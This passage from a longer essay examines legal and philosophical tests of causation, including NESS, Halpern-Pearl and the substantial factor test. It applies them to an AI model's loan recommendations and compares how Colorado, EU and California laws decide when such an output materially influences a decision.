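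The argument works only because the causal model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Without it, the two throws play identical roles and both count as causes. Halpern concludes that, in general, a preemption claim needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body. For a loan decision, that variable might be whether the officer had opened the AI model's report before refusing.

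Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also used this machinery to define "sufficient" in his own way. He found that the resulting version of NESS agreed with the Halpern-Pearl definition on every example in his paper with Pearl. Beckers argues that this version does not formalise NESS correctly, because it can fail to count something as a cause even when the result depended on it. He also gives a case in which his own formalisation of NESS disagrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

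His abstract case fits a bank well. Suppose the bank automatically refuses any application that no officer reviews by a deadline, and that officers follow the model when they review an application. The model recommends refusal, but nobody opens the file, and the application lapses. Let V be 1 if an officer reviews the file and L be 1 if the application lapses, so that L = 1 − V and D = max(min(A, V), L). The lapse alone is sufficient for the refusal. The unread recommendation does not complete any sufficient set, so it is not a NESS cause. But if we hold V at 1, the refusal depends on the recommendation, and the rest of the second clause is also satisfied. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the unread recommendation is therefore a cause of the refusal.

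The definitions compare as follows when we ask whether the model's recommendation caused the refusal:

| Case | But-for | NESS | Counterfactual NESS | Halpern-Pearl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and officer both favour refusal, and either is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model recommends refusal, and the underwriter would have refused otherwise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model recommends granting, and the underwriter refuses | No | Yes | No | No |
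| Nobody reads the recommendation, and the application lapses | No | No | No | Yes |

Counterfactual NESS gives the most plausible answer in all four rows, but in the third only if the model leaves out the extra variable M.

### Normality

Halpern came to think that equations alone cannot settle what caused what. In one of his examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote as a precaution, and the victim survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, just as a forest fire might require either lightning or a match, so the two equations have the same form. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the cases alike. If it counts the match as a cause of the fire, it must also count the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though there was no poison to neutralise.

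Halpern's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are. When we change variables to show that the result depends on the cause, we may use only situations at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote mattered, we would have to imagine that the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds no antidote. Adding the poison makes the situation less normal, while leaving out the antidote makes it more normal. Halpern treats this imagined situation as not comparable with the actual one, so we may not use it.

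The ranking can reflect how often things happen, as well as moral rules, conventions and legal standards. Including these norms brings back the judgements about proper conduct that Wright wanted to keep out of factual causation. Halpern himself worries that the ranking gives the modeller too much freedom, since a suitable one can make almost any causal claim false.

The loan example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the model and the officer both favour refusal, and either is enough to produce it. Suppose also that the model rarely recommends refusal, while this officer nearly always favours it. To show that the recommendation was a cause, we have to imagine a situation in which neither favours refusal. That situation is more normal for the model but less normal for the officer, so it is ruled out if we rank situations as Halpern does in the antidote case. It is also the only situation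 that could show that the officer's view was a cause. Neither then counts as a cause of the refusal, which is the same result that made the but-for test unacceptable.

We may be able to handle the antidote case without appealing to normality. If we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, its actual value is "no", and the antidote stops being a cause under both NESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition, for much the same reason that Billy's throw does.

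### Whether decisions fall under causal laws

The NESS test requires causal laws. People can roughly state such laws for fire and poison, but nobody can state one that specifies when a loan officer refuses an application. Writing D = max(A, H) does not supply that law, because the equation assumes that the officer responds to the inputs in a fixed way, which may be what the parties dispute.

Hart and Honoré did not apply their test to reasons for action, and Wright notes that Honoré continued to insist on this restriction. Wright drops the restriction and regards mental processes as physical processes that follow causal laws, although these laws are more complex and harder to observe than those that govern fires. He thinks this leaves room for free will, because people reason toward goals and learn from experience.

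Puppe disagrees. According to her joint article with Wright, she thinks that subjecting decisions to causal laws would contradict free will, and that nobody is entitled to assume psychological laws they can neither state nor prove. She proposes a separate concept of causation for decisions, in which causing a person's decision means giving them a reason for it that they accept, even if they also have other reasons.

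In practice the two tests are nearly the same. For Wright, it is enough that the person considered the information and that it counted in favour of the decision. If the officer read the recommendation and treated it as a ground for refusing, it was a cause, even if the officer would have refused anyway. If the officer never opened the report, it was not a cause under either test. This is an attractive result, and a court could reach it without deciding whether people have free will.

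But if Puppe can reach this conclusion without any laws, the laws add little. The case turns on the finding that the officer accepted the recommendation as a reason, and the NESS test doesn't help us make that finding. Knowing how a poison works helps to establish what happened in a poisoning, but here we need to know what happened in the officer's mind before we can apply the test.

A bank's written policy may require officers to refuse whenever the model recommends it. The recommendation is then in the "if" part of a rule, but Wright and Puppe, following Mill, deny that such rules are causal laws, so on their view the policy cannot fill the gap. A rule has an effect only when somebody recognises that its conditions are met and acts on it. The policy is therefore good evidence of how an officer probably treated the recommendation, but the officer may have ignored the policy in a particular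 case.

The two approaches can give different answers when advice influences a decision without the person accepting it as a reason. Suppose the officer sees the recommendation first and then, without noticing, reads the file more harshly than usual. The officer sincerely gives the applicant's irregular income as the only reason for the refusal. On Puppe's account the recommendation was not a cause, because the officer never accepted it as a reason. This seems wrong if the officer would have found the same income acceptable on another day. Wright's general theory can count the recommendation as a cause, since it was part of the process that produced the refusal, but his practical test does not help to show this. To show it, we would need to know how recommendations affect the way people read files, and Puppe says we don't have psychological laws of that kind.

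Decisions may also be partly random. Fumerton and Kress argue that NESS presupposes determinism, because no set of conditions is sufficient for a result that might not have followed. They imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom happens to decay. Planting the bomb surely causes the explosion, but it belongs to no set of conditions that guaranteed the explosion. Similarly, if an officer refuses 70% of applications when the model recommends refusal and 20% when it does not, and nothing else determines which applications are refused, no recommendation is a NESS cause of any refusal.

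Wright replies that a partly random world still has causal laws, but this does not identify a sufficient set for the refusal. Puppe believes that illnesses such as cancer are partly random, and for these she would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the result. Wright rejects this. If we extended Puppe's rule to the officer, the recommendation would be a cause of every refusal that followed it, including those the officer might well have made without it.

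When an officer treats the advice as a reason, neither Wright's test nor Puppe's requires that reason to have a minimum weight. If an officer has nine good grounds for refusing a loan and finds the model's agreement slightly reassuring, the officer has still counted the recommendation in favour of refusal. The recommendation is therefore a cause, just as it would be if the officer had no other ground. Wright accepts that tiny contributions are causes and relies on a separate rule of liability to excuse the people responsible for them.

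## The substantial factor test

Unlike the NESS test, the substantial factor test counts conduct as a cause only if it played a substantial part in producing the result. American courts came to use the phrase "substantial factor" for two different purposes, which led to much of the later trouble with the test.

### A bog fire and two Restatements

The legal scholar Jeremiah Smith proposed the phrase "substantial factor" in 1911–12. According to Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, the prevailing view then excused defendants from the improbable consequences of their wrongs, which Smith thought arbitrary. He wanted courts to ask instead whether the wrong was a substantial factor in the damage, meaning a considerable rather than a trifling one. He proposed this test for proximate cause. For factual cause, he kept the but-for test, except when simultaneous causes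 were each sufficient to produce the damage.

The second purpose comes from the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that a railway engine had started a fire in a bog, which smouldered until 12 October 1918, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great forest fires arrived. On this account, the bog fire preempted the forest fire. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin, and the jury also had to decide whether the fires had merged or a larger fire had swept over the bog fire first. Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co* reports that the trial judge told the jurors that in either case the railway was liable if the bog fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. They awarded Anderson $2,162.83.

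Weigand reads the decision as requiring proof that the railway's fire would have been enough by itself. The judge's instruction did not require this proof or define "substantial".

The American Law Institute included both uses of "substantial factor" in its first two Restatements of Torts (1934 and 1965). Under section 431, negligent conduct was a "legal cause" of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about and no rule of law relieved the defendant of liability. Under section 432, conduct was not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it, except where two forces were actively operating and each was sufficient to cause the harm. The phrase therefore relaxed the but-for test in cases like the merged fires and added a second requirement in all other cases.

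The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes the second part as making any but-for cause automatically substantial. The drafters' comment on section 431 contradicts this, because it requires the negligence to be a substantial factor as well as a but-for cause.

Section 433 of the Second Restatement lists what to consider in deciding whether conduct was substantial:

- how many other factors contributed to the harm, and how large their effect was
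- whether the conduct created a force that operated continuously until the harm, or only a situation that was harmless until other forces, for which the defendant was not responsible, acted on it
- how much time passed

The 1934 list also included whether the result looked "highly extraordinary" in hindsight. The Institute removed this factor in 1948, reasoning that it confused a question of policy with one of fact.

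The second consideration counts against almost any AI advice, because a recommendation harms nobody until an officer acts on it, and the vendor is not usually responsible for what the officer does. This is true even if the officer follows every recommendation, so the consideration is a poor measure of how much the advice influenced the decision.

### Material contribution in England and Australia

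British courts apply a similar test with a lower threshold. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed silicosis after years of breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinders that the employer had failed to fit with working extraction, and some came from hammers whose dust nobody knew how to remove. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinders' dust had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too trivial to matter in law.

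Silicosis gets worse with more dust, so each source's contribution is easy to see, but a refusal does not vary in degree. *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) is a closer comparison. A hospital patient was too weak to clear her airway when she vomited, and she suffered brain damage. Negligent care and an illness that was nobody's fault had both weakened her. The Court of Appeal allowed her claim because the negligence had made a more than negligible contribution to her weakness, although doctors could not establish whether she would have escaped injury without the negligence. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council doubted that *Bailey* had departed from the but-for test, so it is unclear how far material contribution is an alternative to that test.

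Australian courts once had more freedom in deciding what counts as a cause. In *March v Stramare*, a drunk driver hit a truck that someone had parked in the middle of a road at night. The High Court relied on common sense as well as the but-for test and held that the parking was a cause of the crash. Most Australian states have since passed statutes that require negligence to be a "necessary condition" of the harm, except in exceptional cases. In *Strong v Woolworths* (2012), the High Court suggested that negligence that materially contributed to the harm without being a necessary condition might qualify as an exceptional case.

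### Whether causation comes in degrees

The best defence of the substantial factor test starts from the idea that one cause can contribute more than another. If so, it makes sense to ignore contributions below some level, and a vague word for that level is no stranger than "tall" or "heavy". The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that the law already depends on such degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Moore's work, lists the doctrines that seem to presuppose them:

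- **Dividing liability.** Courts use the strength of each party's causal connection, along with fault, to divide liability among several parties. This matters most under strict liability, which does not depend on fault.
- **Aiding and redirecting.** The balance-of-evils defence protects someone who does harm to prevent a greater one. Its availability seems to depend on how much the person contributed, as when someone only helps nature or another person to cause the harm, or turns a runaway tram from five people towards one.
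- **Acceleration.** The same defence seems to be easier to use when the person only hastened a harm that was about to happen anyway. An example is a climber who cuts loose a doomed companion before both of them fall.
- **Remoteness.** A cause's contribution seems to "peter out" as its effects get further away in time and space.

Degrees of causation would also help with unequal causes, such as a small fire that merges with one large enough to destroy a house by itself. Courts that differ over liability for the smaller fire may be disagreeing about whether it contributed enough.

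In the loan example, the test could dismiss a recommendation that only slightly reassured an officer who already had nine good grounds for refusing.

These doctrines are weaker evidence about causation itself. A court that gives one party a larger share may be responding to how directly or predictably the harm followed from that party's conduct. The Institute took this kind of view in its Third Restatement (2010), whose reporters' notes include the statement that "there are no degrees of factual cause". Strict liability is Moore's best reply, because fault cannot explain the division there. But even if he is right that causation comes in degrees, a jury would still need a cut-off for "substantial", even with the numerical measures that some theorists have proposed.

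### No unit of measurement

The lack of a cut-off mattered in *Burrage v. United States*. Joshua Banka died in 2010 after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage, as well as oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of the drug the defendant sold. Neither medical expert could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, although one testified that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause.

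The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count. Justice Scalia compared the case with baseball. Everyone would agree that a team's 1–0 win resulted from its first batter's home run, he wrote, but they would not say the same of a 5–2 win. The NESS test would count the home run as a cause of both wins, because in the 5–2 game the home run and any two of the team's other runs were enough to win.

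The government told the Court that its test excluded contributions that were "too insubstantial", but could not specify how large a contribution had to be. Scalia objected that this left it unclear whether the drug had to make death 50 percent more likely, or whether 15 or even 5 percent would be enough.

The holding in *Burrage* is narrower than this criticism. The Court was interpreting the words "results from" in a criminal statute, where it resolves doubts in the defendant's favour. It did not decide how the statute applies to a drug that would have been enough to kill by itself, and it noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. *Burrage* therefore does not prevent a legislature from choosing the looser standard, as Colorado did when it put "substantial factor" into its 2024 law on AI systems. But courts applying that standard would still need to answer Scalia's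 question about percentages.

### Fact, policy and the jury

The Second Restatement uses "substantial" to refer to what reasonable people regard as a cause in the popular sense, "in which there always lurks the idea of responsibility", so the term was not meant to be purely factual. Two jurors could therefore agree about everything that went through a loan officer's mind and still disagree about whether the recommendation was a substantial factor, because only one of them thinks software companies should pay for bad advice. Wright considers the test useless for this reason and quotes the torts scholar Dan Dobbs, who called it "not so much a test as an incantation".

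Some scholars have welcomed the test's mixture of the factual question with the question of responsibility. In 1992 David Fischer found it useful for cases in which several people each failed to act and no single failure made a difference. An example is an AI system that fails to warn an officer who ignores all warnings. Wright replied that combining the two questions answers neither. By 2005 Fischer had also concluded that the test was no longer useful.

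The Third Restatement dropped the phrase "substantial factor" because people could read it as either stricter or looser than the but-for test. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021) shows how both readings could arise. A nurse practitioner saw Laura Doull three times about shortness of breath and negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. Doull later died of a resulting disease. The defence's expert testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to have changed the outcome. The jury applied the but-for test and found negligence but no causation.

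Doull's family argued that the judge should have used the substantial factor test because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed because a harm can have many but-for causes, so the but-for test does not require the defendant's conduct to be the only one. The state's model instruction had defined a substantial factor as "a material and important ingredient", which could excuse someone whose negligence was necessary for the harm but seemed minor. Jurors who thought the negligence itself was substantial might also impose liability without deciding whether it had any effect. This second risk is serious for AI systems, because a jury could easily call a model's outrageous error substantial even if the officer never looked at the output.

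The court abandoned the test in cases of ordinary negligence and merged fires, but kept it for asbestos and other toxic exposures, where it is often impossible to prove which exposure was necessary. A concurring opinion defended the test as "steady and successful" in practice. The majority saw no evidence of this, and noted that the trial judge had called the law "somewhat confused". *Doull* is now the authority for the state's jury instruction on *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024).

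The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court counted more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions as requiring but-for causation in most cases. The substantial factor test has survived in some of the others. California's Supreme Court approved it as a general instruction in 1991, partly because a study had found that almost a quarter of people misunderstood "proximate cause", some taking it to mean "approximate cause". Weigand, who later represented the defendants in *Doull*, cites decisions from Idaho (2007) and New Jersey (2014) that treat the two tests as mutually exclusive. Scalia listed several states whose criminal courts had accepted a "substantial" or "contributing" factor as enough.

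### What "substantial" could mean for advice

For an AI system's output, "substantial" could refer to the weight the officer gave it, its effect on the probability of refusal, or its place in the bank's procedure. In a single refusal, the output can be substantial in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose the bank's system gives the officer three outputs. It recommends refusal, and the officer is free to ignore this recommendation but treats it as the main reason for refusing. It summarises the file with the applicant's debts listed before their income, and the officer doesn't notice the order. It also certifies that the file is complete, and the bank does not let officers record a decision without this certificate. If the system had withheld the certificate, staff would have checked the file by hand and the officer would have decided a day later. Given all three outputs, the chance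 of refusal was 97%.

| Output | Weight in the officer's reasoning | Chance of refusal if it had been different | Place in the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Main reason | 95% with no recommendation | Optional |
| Order of the summary | None | 70% with income listed first | Optional |
| Certificate | None | 97% with a check by hand | Required |

Each output is substantial in exactly one sense.

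The recommendation's place in the bank's procedure is the easiest to prove, because the bank's written rules show it before anyone applies for a loan. But it is a poor measure of causation, because the bank could make the recommendation mandatory or optional on paper without changing how any officer decides.

The effect on probability is closer to what people usually mean by influence, but it depends on the rest of the applicant's file. The recommendation adds only two percentage points here because the applicant's missed payments would probably have led to a refusal anyway. For a borderline applicant, the same recommendation might add forty. This reading also fails for the merged fires that made the test attractive, because removing either fire leaves the probability of destruction at 100%.

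Judging a factor by its weight in the officer's reasoning avoids that problem, since an officer can rely heavily on two reasons that are each sufficient. This approach also fits how the Supreme Court once used "substantial factor" for decisions. Under *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), once an employee showed that discrimination was a "motivating" or "substantial" factor in an employer's decision, the employer had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. If "substantial" had meant that the factor changed the outcome, no employer could have proved this. Congress later removed the but-for requirement from that part of Title VII.

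On this reading, the recommendation is a substantial factor but the order of the summary is not, even though the order did far more to make a refusal likely. The officer could not report giving the order any weight, so an applicant who relied on the officer's testimony would never learn that it mattered.

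## Laws that ask how far a system influenced a decision

In a tort case, a court decides after the harm whether someone's conduct caused it. Recent laws on automated decisions instead use causal language to determine which AI systems a company must tell people about and when people can ask for a human to review the result. A bank, for example, therefore has to apply these tests itself, sometimes before it has received any applications. Colorado, the European Union and California each require a different connection between an AI system's output and the decision.

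### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, or that were a substantial factor in making one. To be a substantial factor, the system's output had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome", which is a much looser test than the one in tort law.

The act never took effect, because the legislature replaced it in May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that standard, the technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending,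 classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

In the loan example, a recommendation can be capable of altering an outcome without affecting it. Suppose the officer refuses a loan if the model recommends refusal or the officer favours it (D = max(A, H)), and in this case both are true. Changing the recommendation would not change the decision. It would have changed the decision if the officer had favoured granting the loan, so the recommendation was still capable of altering the outcome. Of the four simple equations for the officer, only D = H, where the officer ignores the model, makes the recommendation incapable of altering any outcome. A bank could therefore apply the 2024 test by studying how its officers work. To find out whether an output affected the outcome, it would also have to know about the particular applicant.

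The new act requires the bank to notify applicants before it uses a system to materially influence a decision, but at that point the bank can't know whether the recommendation will affect the outcome. In practice, it will have to give notice whenever the recommendation might affect the outcome, which is close to the 2024 test.

If the system materially influenced a refusal, the bank must also give the applicant a plain-language description of the system's role within thirty days. In doing so, the bank makes a causal claim that could be wrong. The definition also matters for discrimination claims, because a developer is liable under the act only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision and the bank used the system in a way the developer intended or provided for.

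### Whether the bar rose or fell

Lawyers describe the change differently. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses an earlier proposal to replace the 2024 act, calls "materially influence" a higher bar than the old test. The law firm ZwillGen takes the second requirement to mean that the output "actually affects the outcome". But Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* summarises the new test as whether the output is a "substantial factor" that affects the outcome, which makes the first requirement sound unchanged.

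On paper, the new act sets a higher bar than the 2024 definition of "substantial". The 2024 definition did not require the output to have any particular weight or an actual effect, while the new act requires at least some weight and an actual effect. Readers who think the bar fell are probably comparing the labels instead of the definitions, since "non-de minimis" sounds weaker than "substantial".

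The act's threshold is still low compared with California's. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that the act sets a "significantly lower threshold" than California does by covering any factor that is more than de minimis. It asked for rules presuming that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

### Whether a redundant score escapes

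How much the threshold rose depends on what "affects the outcome" means when the model and the officer both favour refusal and either one's view alone would have led to it. If the phrase means but-for causation, the model's recommendation did not affect the outcome, and the bank does not have to explain the recommendation's role to the applicant.

The list that follows the phrase suggests a broader meaning. It includes recommending and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome, and it ends with altering *how* someone makes the decision, which an output can do without changing the result. This meaning is similar to Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition, under which a cause must affect how the decision came about. But under the broader meaning, the second requirement excludes little, since nearly any recommendation that an officer takes seriously will meet it.

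The narrower meaning has a worse consequence. Suppose a bank buys models from two vendors, both models recommend refusal, and either recommendation would have been enough. Neither output is a but-for cause, so the bank would owe the applicant no explanation, although it would have owed one if it had bought only one model. This is the same problem as in the example of the two fires. Because the act is meant to tell people how companies make decisions about them, the broader meaning seems more likely to be right, although the text does not rule out the narrower one.

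### What the Colorado rules presume

The act allows the state's Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026).

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may fall short of substantial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 therefore brought back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had just removed, and this time the phrase did require weight. Standard 2 does not specify how much larger the other factors' role must be, so Scalia's question about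 percentages remains open.

Both standards presumed that an output materially influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, it was consistent with the outcome, and the decision-maker either reviewed it or saw information it had screened. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the standards differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut this presumption.

Under Standard 1, a bank could show that its officer recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never looked at the output, or decided using a documented cut-off that the bank applied consistently. Any of these is good evidence that the output made no difference. Under Standard 2, the bank could show that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that the officer had the necessary authority and understanding. This shows that the officer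 was able to decide without the model, but not that they did.

For example, suppose an applicant has a steady income but large debts, and the file would support either decision. The officer reads all of it, cannot decide, and refuses because the model recommends refusal. The bank could offer all the evidence that Standard 2 lists, because the officer reviewed other information, made a decision consistent with it, and had the authority and understanding to decide. Yet the recommendation was a but-for cause of the refusal. To reach the right result, an investigator would have to rely on the standard's other wording about the size of each factor's role.

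Businesses preferred Standard 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Standard 1 would apply to people who had independently reached the same result as the system. The department adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of October 2026. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) supported this choice but argued that the presumption still "conflates correlation with causation".

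Crenshaw is right that agreement between the officer and the model is weak evidence of influence, since both use the same file. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and a bank can show what its officer read much more easily than a refused applicant can. Crenshaw objects more persuasively that the presumption penalises accuracy. As a model improves, it will agree with careful officers more often, so the bank will have to document more of their decisions.

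The interim draft also let companies rebut the presumption by pointing to consistently applied cut-offs, which covers some cases where the score was redundant. If the bank refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, it would have refused an applicant at 45% whatever the model recommended, and it can prove this from its records. If the officer's own view, rather than a cut-off, would have been enough for a refusal, the bank needs evidence of what the officer did.

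The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes them as presuming material influence if the output is a score or recommendation about a person and the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney lists a decision inconsistent with the output among the evidence that can rebut the presumption, but does not list consistency as a condition for it. The company can also show that the decision-maker had enough time for an independent review, evidence that was not on the August list.

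In the rules' hiring example, a manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. According to Staney, the employer cannot rebut it if the manager picks the highest-ranked candidate without considering anything else.

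These rules may not be enforced for some time. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to challenge the 2024 act as unconstitutional. The US Justice Department intervened on the company's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April, a few weeks before the legislature replaced it. According to Staney, enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge.

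### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract.

Because of the word "solely", Article 22 tests what the person contributed, whereas Colorado's acts test what the system contributed. A recommendation can be the main reason for a refusal, and a but-for cause of it, without the refusal being solely automated. But a person's signature is not enough to avoid Article 22. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all relevant data. An officer who approves every recommendation (D = A) does not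 meet this standard.

Article 22 seemed to leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people by how likely they are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

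In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender usually could not explain how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

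Under the ruling, SCHUFA's score counts as a decision if it has enough influence on the lender's later decision. Oddly, this means that whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what a lender does afterwards. The finding about "almost all cases" is also evidence of a general pattern, which would fit either a lender that follows the score or one that examines each applicant's debts independently and usually reaches the same conclusion.

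The wording of the test also differs between languages. The English version refers to how strongly the lender draws on the score, which suggests the score's weight in the lender's reasoning. In German, the language of the case, the contract must *depend* decisively on the score (*maßgeblich abhängt*). If a low score and the officer's own view are each enough for a refusal, the officer may have drawn strongly on the score even though the refusal did not depend on it. The Court did not have to choose between these meanings because, in the case before it, a low score nearly always led to refusal.

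German courts have since divided over how an applicant can prove this link. Some infer it from lenders' general practice, while others require proof that a particular lender drew strongly on the score in the applicant's own case. General practice is the best evidence available when an agency calculates a score, because the agency has to know then whether Article 22 applies, and no lender has used the score yet. But if an applicant wants compensation for one refusal, general practice cannot show that the score caused it. Requiring proof about the single case is more accurate, but it is hard on applicants, who cannot see the lender's file. Colorado's presumption reduces this difficulty by requiring the company to produce the evidence.

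### "Materially influencing" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has wording very similar to Colorado's. It lists uses of AI that are normally "high-risk" and subject to stricter rules, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's introductory text defines a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome.

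Article 6(3) lists four kinds of system that can qualify:

- one that performs a narrow procedural task
- one that improves the result of work a person has already completed
- one that looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
- one that does preparatory work for an assessment

The AI Act and Colorado's law use similar wording, but the AI Act applies its test to a system and its intended use, usually before anyone has used it, while Colorado's definition refers to an output's effect on a decision. A provider can therefore claim the AI Act's exemption without examining any actual decision, and a system that does not qualify stays high-risk even if one officer ignores everything it recommends.

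The bank's model is high-risk however little it influences decisions. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation. A model that predicts whether an applicant will repay does this, so the bank cannot avoid the classification by proving that its officers rarely follow the model.

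In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws. The proposal for Article 22 would make clear that a company can treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal for the AI Act would delay the application of the high-risk rules. Neither would replace the causal wording, so "solely" and "materially influencing" would still have to be interpreted.

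### California and human involvement

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

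- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This test does not measure how much the output influenced the decision, despite the word "substantially". An officer who meets all three conditions takes the system outside the rules, even if they follow the model's recommendation on every application. The undecided officer who refused because of the model would also take it outside the rules, although the recommendation was a but-for cause of the refusal. The advantage is that a business can comply by organising its work properly, without having to establish what anyone was thinking.

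Colorado's act also describes what a human reviewer should do, but for a different purpose. If a system materially influenced a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which the bank must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, and the main factors behind it.

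Colorado's definition is more demanding than California's because the reviewer has to avoid defaulting to the output, in addition to analysing the relevant information as California requires. This extra condition is partly causal, because it concerns how the reviewer would respond if the output were wrong. One review can't establish that, since a reviewer who agrees with the model after careful thought makes the same decision as one who defaults to it. According to Staney, Colorado's adopted rules also prohibit AI from assisting in the review and require the company to finish it within 45 days.

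The two definitions also have different legal effects. Human involvement before the decision keeps a system outside California's rules, whereas Colorado's meaningful human review comes after an unfavourable decision by a system the act already covers, and does not cancel the output's influence. However, the evidence that can rebut Colorado's presumption closely resembles California's three conditions, since it includes independent review, authority and understanding. If officials accept it too readily, Colorado's test of influence could become a test of procedure like California's.

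None of these laws covers every output that affects a decision. Colorado's act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The summary that listed the applicant's debts before their income raised the chance of a refusal more than the recommendation did. But if it came from a separate tool that did nothing else, the act probably wouldn't cover it.

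### The loan example under each law

The table shows whether each law would cover the output in four versions of the loan example, assuming that the law applies to the bank. In the last three rows, the officer understands the output, studies the whole file and has the authority to decide. The GDPR column is for a score calculated by an outside agency, as in the SCHUFA case. The AI Act has no column because the model counts as high-risk under it in every row.

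| Case | Colorado 2024: capable of altering the outcome | Colorado 2026: affects the outcome | GDPR: solely automated, or lender draws strongly on the score | California: no human involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer approves every recommendation without reading the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer is undecided, and the recommendation tips the decision to refusal | Yes | Yes, but the bank might rebut the presumption | Unclear | No |
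| Model and officer both favour refusal, and either is enough | Yes | Disputed; no if it means but-for causation | Unclear | No |
| Model recommends granting, and the officer refuses | Yes, if the officer sometimes follows the model | Probably not | No | No |

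## When the person's own choice breaks the chain

A vendor can accept that its model influenced a decision and still deny responsibility for the result, because a person made the decision. In the loan example, the vendor would argue as follows:

1. A free and informed choice is a new beginning. The person who makes it causes what follows, and earlier events are only background.
2. The officer's refusal was a free and informed choice.
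3. Therefore, the model's recommendation did not cause what followed the refusal.

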